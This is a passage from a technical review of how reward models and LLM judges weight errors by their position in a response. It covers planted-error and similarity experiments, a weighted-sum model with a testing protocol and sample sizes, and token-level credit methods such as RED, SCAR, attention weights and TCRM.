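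This produced 7,200 pairs. The total suggests that each pair contained one error, so an 8,000-token response yielded eight pairs, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. One pair per insertion point gives 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairs for each instruction and type of error, and 36 × 100 × 2 = 7,200. Putting all of a response's errors into a single pair would have given only 1,600.

Huang and colleagues tested two models and measured accuracy:

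- Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model, was more accurate when the error was near the end. The length of the response affected it less than it affected GPT-4o.
- GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, was more accurate when the error was near the beginning or the end than when it was in the middle. It did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy generally declined as they got longer.

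If the Skywork model judged responses mainly by their openings, it should have caught early errors best, so the result counts against the idea that scorers grade the opening. It is harder to say how strongly, because the paper presents the results as heatmaps (grids in which colour stands for accuracy) and describes the trends in words, without giving the size of the difference between early and late errors or a significance test. It also doesn't report score loss, which could have been calculated from the Skywork model's existing scores. A model that penalises early errors more heavily but less consistently, like the one in the example above, would produce the same heatmap.

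Individual cells in the heatmaps are also noisy. Each cell covers 100 pairs for one length, one insertion point and one type of error, so an observed accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Broad trends are more reliable because they combine cells. For 8,000-token responses, comparing the first four insertion points with the last four would use 400 pairs on each side for each type of error.

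The harmful phrases are a cleaner test of position than the factual errors. GPT-4o wrote each factual error to fit its immediate context, so an error near the end differs from one near the beginning and may be easier to spot. For example, the end of a response often restates earlier points, so a false statement there may contradict an earlier statement. The prepared harmful phrases don't depend on the context in this way. The paper reports the late advantage for the Skywork model without separating the two types, so its description doesn't show whether the advantage was equally large for both.

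#### An untested explanation

Huang and colleagues suggest that the late advantage comes from the training data. Both texts in a preference pair begin with the same instruction and differ only in the response that follows. The model may therefore learn to attend mostly to the latter half of its input.

This could explain why a reward model gives the prompt less weight than the response, but not why it would give the end of a response more weight than the beginning, since both come after the instruction. For that, the model would have to learn a broader rule that later text matters more, and the paper offers no evidence that it did.

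In another experiment, the researchers built 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by response length and trained scalar models on each group. Overall accuracy was stable across the groups. The paper doesn't report a planted-error test of these models, which could have shown whether training on longer responses changes the late advantage.

Only one model of each type was tested, and both date from 2024. The Skywork model scored 68.2% on the main benchmark. A smaller scalar model from the same developer's next generation, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest score, 74.9%. No planted-error results are reported for that model or the benchmark's other scalar models, so the late advantage may be specific to one model.

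#### What GPT-4o had in its prompt

In the main benchmark, GPT-4o either scored each response separately or chose the best from a set. The paper says its main table uses the second method, but it doesn't say which one it used for the planted-error test. The method affects how to interpret GPT-4o's results.

If GPT-4o chose between the two copies, it read both in one prompt, and a bias towards the first or second copy could affect its accuracy. If the order was random, this bias would pull accuracy towards 50%, most strongly where the error was hard to notice. If the copy without the planted error always came first, a preference for the first copy would raise accuracy at every depth. Huang and colleagues compare GPT-4o's weakness to "lost in the middle", an earlier finding that language models use information in the middle of a long input less well. But a prompt with two copies would be about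 twice as long as the response, so its middle would be near the end of the first copy rather than the middle of either one.

If GPT-4o instead scored each copy separately, there would be no ordering bias, but it could give both copies the same score, which the main benchmark counts as a failure. A judge that never detected the error and always tied the copies would have an accuracy of 0%, not 50%. The fall in accuracy on longer responses could then mean either that GPT-4o detected fewer errors or that it detected them but gave them too little weight to change the score.

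GPT-4o caught errors better at the beginning and end than in the middle, which would make both the opening and the ending important.

### Altered sentences in similarity scores

Some LLM judges react more strongly to early changes, at least when comparing documents. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, which first appeared in April 2026, a judge reads a Wikipedia passage and a copy with one altered sentence, then rates how similar they are in meaning from 0 to 100. The alteration negates the sentence, swaps "and" and "or", or replaces a name, place or date with another from the same article. A lower rating means the judge treated the change as more serious.

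The researchers tested five models in the first version of the paper and seven in the revised version, including GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 and the open-weight Gemma 4. In the first version, they negated statements by putting "not" straight after the main verb, as in "published not", so a lower rating could have been a reaction to bad grammar. In the revised version, they used more natural negations, such as "did not publish".

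To vary the position, the researchers kept the altered sentence and changed how much text surrounded it. They included zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, which gives 100 combinations and passages of up to 19 sentences. They scored at least 100 documents for each combination.

The largest reported difference between positions was 16.5 points, between GPT-4o's ratings when a negated sentence came first and its ratings when that sentence came last. This is the earth mover's distance, the average number of points by which the ratings in one set would have to shift to match the other set. It doesn't show which position got higher ratings, and it reflects differences in spread as well as in average. With about 100 ratings on each side, it would be above zero by chance even if position had no effect.

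The average early bias is a better guide to the usual effect. It is the mean rating for late alterations minus the mean for early ones at mirrored positions. It was 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma 4, so both penalised early alterations more. For the other five models it was about one point or less, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost none. In the first version, GPT-5 penalised late alterations slightly more when the surrounding text came from the same article.

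These biases are small compared with the random variation in a single rating. When the judges rated identical pairs of one-sentence documents twice, the two ratings differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the model. Averaging makes the bias visible because 45 mirrored pairs of positions, with at least 100 documents at each, give at least 4,500 ratings on each side, enough to make even a very small effect statistically significant.

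Moving a sentence can also change its context, which is a possible confound. To put a sentence first, the researchers cut everything before it, which may remove background it needs, while a sentence in last place keeps that background. They also surrounded the altered sentence with text from an unrelated article, which gives no useful background in either position. In the first version of the paper, this made the early bias about twice as large for GPT-4o and eight to nine times as large for Claude, so missing background can't be the whole explanation.

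The wording of the prompt also has a large effect on the early bias. The standard prompt divided the scale into four bands, with 76 to 100 for documents with the same or nearly the same meaning. When the researchers removed the band descriptions and asked only for a score from 0 to 100, Gemma 4's early bias fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Perhaps early changes more often led Gemma to choose a lower band, which would take many points off the score at once.

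Early differences counted for more with two of the seven judges, as the weighting claim predicts. But the judges were rating similarity rather than quality, and they always had an unaltered copy to compare against. A scalar reward model has no such copy and no written bands. The passages were also short: the longest had 19 sentences, which would typically make it shorter than the shortest responses in Huang and colleagues' test.

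The two experiments used versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart. In the similarity task, it penalised early changes more than later ones, but it caught planted errors about equally well at either end of a long response, judging from Huang and colleagues' description. The position that affects a judge most may therefore depend on the task and the length of the text, so a bias measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

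### Finding errors in financial documents

A judge can only penalise an error it detects in some way, so it helps to know where language models overlook errors. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, contracts and tender announcements. The errors ranged from impossible dates to totals that don't add up. The models had to list every error they found, quoting the sentence and naming the type of error, and a finding counted only if both were correct.

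In a supplementary analysis, He and colleagues divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an ending. They conclude that models detect errors best in the ending and worst in the middle. Results for six of the nine models they analysed show how well this holds:

| Model | Beginning | Middle | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 7.76 | 6.01 | 9.11 |
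| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |

Seven of the nine models did best when the error was in the ending, although Fin-R1 did almost as well when it was in the beginning (0.63 versus 0.62). Qwen3-14B did best with errors in the beginning and GPT-3.5-turbo with errors in the middle. This analysis does not include GPT-4o, the strongest model in the main results.

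The paper doesn't name the measure behind these figures, and they are hard to reconcile with its main results. Over the whole benchmark, Qwen3-14B found 37.5% of the errors. If the figures were detection rates for the same set of errors, the highest figure for any third of the document would be at least 37.5, but it is 22.67. The analysis probably covers only some of the documents or uses a different measure.

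There was also no matched copy with a correct statement in the same place, and the errors differed from one part of a document to another. Some types of error were much harder to find than others. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 52.3% for errors of general knowledge and 38.0% for errors that required financial reasoning. If the middle sections contained more of the harder errors, models would do worse there even without a position effect. Some errors also have no single position, such as a contradiction between an early paragraph that reports growth of 10.9% and a later table that gives 5.7%.

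The study is only indirect evidence about scoring, since a model may list an error that it would barely penalise. Still, its results give little support to the idea that models read the opening most carefully. The main exception is Qwen3-14B, which He and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised its figure for the beginning by 13.4 points and its figure for the ending by only 3.9, which moved its best result from the ending to the beginning. Qwen3-8B gained more in the ending, so reasoning doesn't consistently favour early errors. The versions without reasoning are closer to a scalar reward model, which writes nothing before it produces a score, and both did best in the ending.

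## Running the tests together and reading the result

A score that stays the same after sentence reversal may come from a scorer that ignores order or from one that depends mostly on the opening. Each of the four tests leaves some kinds of scorer indistinguishable, but these differ from test to test, so combining tests can settle what no single test can. A simple model of the score shows which results each kind of scorer would produce.

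### A weighted-sum model

Divide a response into ten segments of equal length, and let q_i be the quality of the segment in place i. The model is

score = w_1·q_1 + w_2·q_2 + … + w_10·q_10 − c·D.

The weights w add up to 1. D is the disorder of the text, from 0 for the original order to 1 for full reversal, and c is the number of points that full reversal costs. For a text with fewer segments, the scorer uses the weights of the places that remain, rescaled to add up to 1. Five idealised scorers differ only in their weights and in c:

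- The coherent reader has a weight of 0.1 on every place and a positive c.
- The adder also has a weight of 0.1 on every place, but its c is zero, so order doesn't matter.
- The opening grader has a weight of 0.5 on each of the first two places.
- The ending grader has a weight of 0.5 on each of the last two places, counted from the end of whatever text it receives.
- The limited reader has a weight of 1/6 on each of the first six places, because its software drops everything after a token limit.

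The last three also have a c of zero.

For prefix truncation, assume as before that each segment's quality has variance 1 and that any two segments correlate at ρ. If the prefix score has weights v and the full score has weights w, then

correlation = [ρ + (1 − ρ)·Σ v_i·w_i] / √([ρ + (1 − ρ)·Σ v_i²] · [ρ + (1 − ρ)·Σ w_i²]).

In the slot swap, damage that reduces a passage's quality by d lowers the score by w_1·d when the passage comes first and by w_10·d when it comes last. The damaged and intact versions are equally disordered, so c cancels and δ = (w_1 − w_10)·d. For the same reason, a planted error at place p lowers the score by w_p·d.

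Reversal lowers the score by Σ w_i·(q_i − q_(11−i)) + c. If the weights are equal, the sum is zero for every response and the score drops by c. Otherwise the sum varies between responses, and it averages zero only if openings and endings are equally good.

The table gives the results for ρ = 0.5. Within a column, cells with the same letter look alike.

| Scorer | Prefix truncation: correlation of first 20% with whole | Slot swap: δ | Reversal: change in score | Planted error: loss by depth |
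|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent reader | 0.86 (a) | Zero (a) | Falls every time | Equal at every depth (a) |
| Adder | 0.86 (a) | Zero (a) | None | Equal at every depth (a) |
| Opening grader | 1.00 | Positive (b) | Rises or falls, zero on average (a) | First two places only |
| Ending grader | 0.67 | Negative | Rises or falls, zero on average (a) | Last two places only |
| Limited reader | 0.88 (a) | Positive (b) | Rises or falls, zero on average (a) | Equal up to place six, then zero |

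The limited reader's 0.88 counts as the same as 0.86 because a tester rarely knows ρ well enough to separate them.

Planted errors come closest to identifying the scorer. They fail only to separate the coherent reader from the adder, which reversal does, so these two tests are enough in the model. With real text, the loss from a planted error also depends on what the surrounding passage does. Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to 300 mathematics problems, which lowered a 3B model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with an answer line and by 4 points when they didn't. On 60 synthetic problems that set out the key quantities early and didn't restate the answer, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points.

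A planted-error profile can show where the important content is rather than how the scorer weighs positions. The slot swap avoids this problem by moving the same passage between positions, but it works only on texts whose parts can be reordered. If the two tests agree, that is much stronger evidence than either result alone. Truncation adds the least, but it is easy to run and can reveal a scorer that reads only up to a token limit, because its prefix scores stop changing once the prefix reaches that limit.

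### One response worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. A response gives ten tips for moving house, and human raters score the tips 6, 6, 5, 8, 4, 6, 7, 5, 6 and 8. The scorer's weights, which the tester doesn't know, are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the first three positions, 0.05 for each of the next six and 0.10 for the last. There is a penalty of 0.4 points for reversing the whole list and 0.1 for exchanging two tips.

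| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| First two tips only | 6.0 |
| All ten tips in reverse order | 6.1 |
| First and last tips exchanged | 6.4 |
| First tip damaged, in its original place | 4.9 |
| First tip damaged and exchanged with the last | 6.0 |

Reversal leaves the score at 6.1 because moving the strong last tip to the front adds 0.4 points and the disorder subtracts the same amount. Since 6.1 is also the plain average of the ten ratings, a tester who stopped at this result would mistake the scorer for an adder.

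Truncation is no more conclusive. Over many responses with ρ = 0.5, this scorer's score for the first two tips would correlate with its full score at 0.95, but an adder would give the same correlation if ρ were 0.8. Scoring the last two tips alone would help tell the two apart, because that score would correlate with the full score at 0.80 for this scorer and at 0.95 for the adder.

For the planted-error test, the tester inserts a true sentence into one copy and a false one into another. The false sentence lowers its tip's quality by four points more than the true one does.

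| Place | Score with true sentence | Score with false sentence | Loss | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 9, each | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The losses add up to 4.0, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The slot swap provides a check on these weights. The damage to the first tip is also worth four points of quality, so the weights predict a δ of (0.30 − 0.10) × 4 = 0.8. The damage lowered the score by 6.1 − 4.9 = 1.2 when the tip was in the first place and by 6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4 when it was in the last, so the measured δ is also 0.8.

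The weights predict a score of 6.5 for the tips in reverse order. The scorer gave 6.1, so the 0.4 difference is the penalty for the tips being out of order.

Real scores would be noisier. If each had a random error of 0.1, each loss would have an error of about 0.14, and a loss of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Changing many places at once makes better use of the same number of scores. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a language model's output to sentences in its context, deletes random subsets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results. In one example, 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only a few mattered.

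A tester could adapt this by putting a sentence in each of the ten places and making each one true in half of the versions and false in the other half, in a balanced pattern. With 20 versions, which need as many scores as the planted-error table, each loss would come from comparing ten scores with ten others, which cuts its error to about 0.045. This gain depends on the losses adding up, though, and a scorer might hardly react to a fifth false sentence after four others.

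### A protocol

1. Collect prompts that ask for ten separate items, such as tips or short reviews, so that all four tests can use the same responses. Get four responses to each from several language models. Add a second set of essays and reports for the planted-error test alone.
2. Sort the prompts into length bands, for example responses under 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 3,000, and 3,000 to 8,000. Check that the scoring software accepts the longest.
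3. Prepare matched pairs of true and false sentences, and rotate them so that each pair appears equally often at every depth. For the slot swap, damage the original first item in half of the responses and the original last item in the other half.
4. Make the sham versions: the true sentence at each depth, the intact items in both orders, and a harmless paraphrase of one item at a time.
5. Score every version with the same prompt and formatting, and keep all the decimal places.
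6. Subtract scores only between versions of one response. Divide the differences by the model's typical spread of scores among unedited responses to one prompt.
7. Average the differences for each prompt, and calculate confidence intervals from these averages.

Comparing the length bands shows whether a weight depends on distance from the start or on relative depth. If an error 900 tokens in lowers the score by the same amount in every band, distance describes the weight better.

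Weak responses are poorly suited to these tests because their scores have little room to fall. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had LLM judges score travel plans and harmlessly altered versions of them. As the number of travellers grew from two to eight, the variance in scores across versions nearly doubled for medium and good plans. For poor plans it fell by about 70%, probably because the scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

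Step 6 uses the spread within a prompt because the total spread includes differences between prompts. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), those differences made up 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. Dividing by the total spread would make the same effect look about a quarter smaller in the model at 64% than in the one at 34%.

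If a language model writes the damaged items, it may also fix typos or change the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Here, the language model would damage the item and then repair its own damaged version, and the tester would compare those two texts, which both carry traces of rewriting. The effects of these traces on the score cancel if damaging and repairing leave similar traces and the traces add to the score independently of the damage. The tester should check this separately for early and late items.

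#### The noise floor

Scoring the same text twice isn't enough to measure noise. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges Zheng and colleagues tested, gave identical scores to repeated inputs, but its scores varied across altered versions of the same eight-person plan, with a variance of about 1.5 for medium and good plans. A scalar reward model is likewise nearly deterministic. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reran three models on different hardware at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.9996 or more, which corresponds to differences of about 3% of a standard deviation.

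Harmless paraphrases give a more realistic floor, but one study's floor can't be reused in another. Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing clearly lowered a reward model's accuracy, while in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) it changed the accuracy of six scalar models by at most 2.1 points. Accuracy can also stay stable when individual scores change a lot, if those changes cancel out.

The useful floor is the early-minus-late difference in score that paraphrases alone produce. Random changes average out over many prompts, but if paraphrasing an early item consistently lowers the score more than paraphrasing a late one, some of the apparent effect of errors may come from the editing itself. Zheng and colleagues' altered versions also included reordered text, which has to be left out of this floor because the tests measure order.

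#### How many prompts

The prompt is the unit of analysis because responses to the same prompt tend to react alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that treating questions about the same passage as independent made a reading test's standard error three times too small. If several prompts share a source text, the cluster should be the source text. Agrawal and Mamidi needed a special estimator for their humour test because one joke could appear in several pairs.

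For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ, Miller's formula reduces to

n = 7.85 · (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / m) / Δ²,

where n is the number of prompts and m is the number of responses to each. Suppose a pilot study puts the variance of the early-minus-late difference at 0.16 between prompts and 0.36 within them. Detecting a Δ of 0.1 then takes about 408 prompts with one response each, 196 with four or 143 with sixteen. More responses help less and less because they don't reduce the variation between prompts.

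The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes and corrects for multiple comparisons. When several scorers rate the same edited texts, a mixed-effects model can analyse all the scores together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking such a model against Miller's estimator, because the model assumes that all clusters vary by the same amount.

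### Deciding before the data arrive

With four tests, several length bands and ten depths, a tester can nearly always find some result that favours the opening. The tester should therefore specify the main comparison in the decision rule in advance. A reasonable choice is the loss in the first fifth minus the loss in the last fifth, alongside δ from the slot swap. The margin could be 0.1 of the within-prompt spread, or the paraphrase floor if that is larger. For normally distributed scores, a shift of 0.1 of the spread changes the winner in about 3% of comparisons between two responses.

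- The scorer weights the opening more if both 95% intervals lie entirely above the margin.
- It weights the ending more if both lie entirely below minus the margin.
- It weights the two about equally if both lie entirely between those limits.
- Any other result is unresolved.

The errors must also lower the score by at least 0.3 of the spread on average. Otherwise, a flaw that barely changes the score would be mistaken for proof of equal weights. Reversal and truncation are secondary tests, and the tester should label any pattern found in only one length band as exploratory.

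This rule requires more data than a test against zero. If the true difference is 0.2 and the margin is 0.1, each test has an 80% chance of showing that the difference exceeds the margin with 196 prompts, but the chance that both do is only about 64% if their errors are independent. Raising that joint chance to about 80% takes around 260 prompts. Establishing near-equality with the same reliability takes about 325.

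Each model should get its own verdict. Fein and colleagues found length biases that ran in opposite directions in different reward models. If position effects also differ in direction, an average over several models could hide them.

### When heavier weight on the opening is right

A scorer can weight the opening more without being faulty, because the opening sometimes matters more. If a user asks for a yes or no followed by reasons, an error in the first line defeats the purpose of the response. A warning to turn off the electricity belongs before the wiring instructions, and a summary at the top of a report may be all that a busy reader sees.

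More generally, some extra weight on early segments is justified because some readers stop before the end. If 90% of those who finish one segment go on to the next, only 39% of readers reach the tenth. An error in the first segment affects about 2.6 times as many people as the same error in the tenth. This argument doesn't apply to a contract or a computer program, where every clause or line takes effect. In a worked calculation, the final answer may deserve the most weight.

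Human ratings of the same edited texts can show whether a scorer's weights match what people want. Each rater should see only one version of a response, since seeing both would reveal the edit. The tester then compares the ratio of early to late loss for raters and for the scorer, because people and reward models use different scales. In the invented example, an error lowered the score three times as much in the first position as in the last. If raters' marks also fell three times as far, the scorer would match their judgment. If they fell only 1.5 times as far, the scorer's weight on the opening, relative to the ending, would be twice that of people. The ratio is unreliable when the late loss is close to zero.

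When raters give their ratings can affect which parts count most. In *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, Mink and Briggs (1965) had people read two contrasting descriptions of a character in either order. Some descriptions dominated the final judgment whether they came first or second. When neither did, the first counted for more if readers gave only one rating, at the end. In *Number averaging behavior*, people heard a series of numbers and estimated the average after each one, and the later numbers had much more influence. Raters should therefore give one mark after reading the whole response, which is also how a reward model scores it.

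A tester also can't assume that people favour openings. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* lists three replications of Solomon Asch's study of first impressions, of which two had mixed results and one failed. One of the mixed replications found only a small advantage for what came first.

The choice of raters matters too. People who skim will miss late errors, so their ratings would justify a scorer that ignores the ending. Careful readers who answer a question about the last segment before rating would set a stricter standard. Before collecting ratings, the tester has to decide which group's judgment the scorer should match.

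## Scores and attention token by token

The tests described so far all score several versions of a response. A scalar reward model also computes a hidden state and attention weights at every token, and several methods use these to trace a score back to particular words. These methods were mostly developed to speed up RLHF. The policy normally receives its whole reward at the last token, so the optimiser has little information about which tokens in a 2,000-token response earned it. Dividing the reward among the tokens may help, and it also suggests where the score comes from.

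### Differences between running scores

The simplest map comes from applying the scoring head at every token and recording each change. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give token t the reward

d_t = r(x, y up to t) − r(x, y up to t − 1).

Suppose the running score is 0.5 after the prompt alone, then 1.7, 1.1 and 2.4 after the three tokens of a very short response. The differences are +1.2, −0.6 and +1.3, which add up to 1.9. This is the final score minus the starting score, because each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

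d_1 + … + d_T = r(x, y) − r(x, empty response).

The starting score depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response to that prompt has the highest total.

Li and colleagues illustrate RED with the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The response starts with "Yes", which gets the largest reward because it settles the answer, and then restates the claim. But RED uses an ordinary reward model, and Nikulkov's halfway results showed that such models' running scores can be close to noise.

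Even an accurate running score shows only where the estimate changed. Suppose a response schedules a meeting for "Tuesday 14 May" when 14 May is a Wednesday. The score cannot reflect the conflict until the date appears, although the wrong word may be "Tuesday". In general, any change in the score that depends on two passages together appears at the later one.

### Removing segments in every combination

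Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, correct for this. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats segments of the response as the players. Each subset of segments is valued at the score the reward model gives it, with the segments in their original order and blanks in place of the rest. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the segments could be put back. Running differences use only one of those orders, left to right.

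The invented scores below show how much this matters. In this example, an empty response scores zero. In the last three rows, the first number is for the opening and the second for the ending.

| | Halves that support each other | Halves that repeat the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the opening alone | 1 | 4 |
| Score of the ending alone | 2 | 4 |
| Score of the whole response | 5 | 4 |
| Credit from running differences | 1 and 4 | 4 and 0 |
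| Shapley values | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Fall in score if that half is removed | 3 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

In the first response, running differences overstate how much more the ending contributes to the score than the opening. In the second, they assign the whole score to the opening, even though this scorer treats the two halves identically.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of segments, or 2^N scores for N segments. Ten segments need 1,024 scores and twenty need more than a million. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of scores so that it grows with N². They arrange the segments in groups and, while varying the segments inside one group, keep or remove each of the other groups as a block. For long responses, they use whole sentences as segments. The method still depends on the reward model scoring fragments sensibly, which the model's training doesn't guarantee.

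Shapley values also describe only the text as written. In one of the paper's examples, a film review calls some scenes disturbing and then praises "a deeply powerful and moving story". A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and "powerful" and "moving" received +2.2 and +4.0. The credit falls near the end because the praise is there, and testing whether its position affected the score would require moving it.

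### The last token's attention weights

A cheaper map uses attention. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the weight that the last token gives to token i:

α_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d).

Here q is a query vector computed at the last token, k_i is a key vector computed at token i, and d is the length of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate weights. Chan and colleagues average the weights over the heads of the last layer, rescale them to add up to 1 over the response, and give token i the reward α_i · r(x, y). This takes little computation beyond what the model already does to score the response.

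An attention weight measures how much the last token draws on the hidden state at position i, not how much the word there affects the score. By the last layer, the hidden state at token 900 can hold information from all 899 tokens before it, so attention to a full stop may bring in content from the opening. Attention also multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a small vector contributes little. Cao and colleagues object that the last layer's weights leave out what earlier layers compute. In their film review example, much of the attention-based credit went to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

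The weights also can't be negative, so an insult in a response that scores +6 gets positive credit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Nikulkov compared the two kinds of map on ProcessBench, a test in which models look for the first wrong step in mathematics solutions. The same reward model averaged 44.9 out of 100 with running scores and 24.7 with attention-based credit. He had trained the model to produce meaningful running scores, so the comparison favours them, but the result is still evidence against using attention to locate errors.

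Faster RLHF training is weaker evidence that a token-by-token map of the score is right. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the usual single reward at the end and 6.55 when attention weights divided the reward among tokens. Giving every token an equal share of the reward raised the average to 6.44, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing which tokens mattered. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than the single reward (6.60 against 7.21) while attention did better (8.32), so the attention weights probably contained useful information there. In Li and colleagues' question-answering experiment, attention-based credit did worse than ordinary training.

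#### Attention to the conversation

*Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one of two papers that measured attention segment by segment, studied the conversation before the response, so its results don't concern position within the response. Dou, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and divided each conversation into five equal segments. Depending on the layer, 33 to 49% of the last token's attention went to the marker at the start of the text, 27 to 40% to the marker between the conversation and the response, and 6 to 20% to the response. No segment of the conversation received more than 7%.

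Dou and colleagues conclude that the model pays too little attention to the conversation, although its five segments together received at least as much attention as the response in every group of layers. More importantly, most of the attention went to two markers with no content of their own, which is another reason not to read the attention weights as shares of the score.

They also deleted the conversation from the front and measured how often the model still preferred the right response:

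| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The small drop at 90% could mean that the model neglects the conversation. It could also mean that the early part seldom matters, since the paper found that the information needed to judge a response tends to be near the end of the conversation. In an illustrative example that tests for neglect more directly, the researchers changed key parts of a conversation so that a good response no longer suited it, and the score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

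The proposed remedy, AttnRM, adds a training objective that increases attention to the relevant parts of the conversation. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. This is evidence that the model uses the conversation better, but it doesn't show whether a flaw lowers the score more at one point in a response than at another.

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) divided the prompt and response together into ten equal stages. Cumulative attention grew fairly steadily across the stages when a reward model judged correctly, but rose abruptly in the later stages when it judged wrongly. Masking the text from the front hardly affected accuracy until about 80% was hidden, after which accuracy fell sharply.

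Zang concludes that reward models focus too much on later tokens. The results do point to the end rather than the opening, but the masking test is weak evidence that later tokens get extra weight. The test masks from the front, where the text is the prompt. Both responses share that prompt, so hiding it removes none of the differences between them. Also, even when every part of a response counts equally, the last part can predict the whole score, and so can the first. Masking from the back as well would give a fairer comparison.

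### Temporally coherent reward models

Nikulkov changed the training so that running scores would have a defined meaning. His method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), produced the modified models that could often pick the better response from its first half. It adds two penalties to the usual loss. With r_k as the running score after token k, they are

lookahead penalty = Σ (r_k − final score)²

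smoothness penalty = Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)².

In each bracket, training uses the second number as a fixed target, so it moves the earlier score towards the later one.

The lookahead penalty makes a running score a forecast of the final score, because the mean gives the smallest average squared error. If three training responses share an opening and finish with scores of 2, 2 and 8, the best running score after that opening is 4. A model that minimised the penalty would give the expected final score for the text so far. The smoothness penalty can produce the same result one token at a time, because each score predicts the next, up to the final score.

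For Llama 3.1 8B, the smoothness penalty alone gave 61.1% accuracy halfway through a response and the lookahead penalty alone gave 77.9%, each at the weight used in the main experiments. Together they gave 84.7%. Stronger penalties made the final score less accurate. Raising the lookahead weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered accuracy on complete responses from 92.7% to 72.8%. Nikulkov says he held the targets fixed because accuracy fell faster when they could move, but his figures show the reverse at nearly every weight. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 83.8% with moving targets and 72.8% with fixed ones.

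#### Are the running scores good forecasts?

Nikulkov tested this in three ways, first by measuring the average error at each depth. Running scores started too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the response went on. Even perfect forecasts would show this pattern, because early text can't fully reveal which response the annotators will choose.

Nikulkov then checked whether the squared error fell as the model received more text. It did, but a gap remained until the end-of-sequence marker, where the score often jumped. His explanation is that the response could still add something right or wrong until the marker appears. The marker has no content, so the jump doesn't come from new information about the topic.

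The third test showed that the running scores are not ideal forecasts. An ideal forecast's remaining error would be unrelated to the current score, but responses with high running scores tended to finish even higher. The running scores therefore change too little in response to text the model has already received, and some of the credit for early text is added later. A map of the differences between running scores would make the later text look more important than it is.

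#### Accuracy on complete responses

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, TCRM left final accuracy almost unchanged. The results on RewardBench 2 vary more:

| Language model | Standard reward model | TCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 68.1 |

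Only models that started with low scores gained much. For the three strongest, scores changed by about one point in either direction, so TCRM does little harm to ordinary scoring but doesn't reliably improve it.

The forecasts also depend on the training data, because they average over the continuations common in it. Halfway through responses, a Llama model trained on one dataset was 84.6% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset but only 58.0% accurate on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on complete HH-RLHF responses was also low, at 62.6%, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of dataset rather than from the forecasts alone.

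#### "What is the capital of Italy?"

The 32B model that scored plain "Rome" above two longer correct answers also scored two wrong ones. Its running scores show where each of these four lost points:

- "It is Rome" lost points on the first two words and gained sharply on "Rome".
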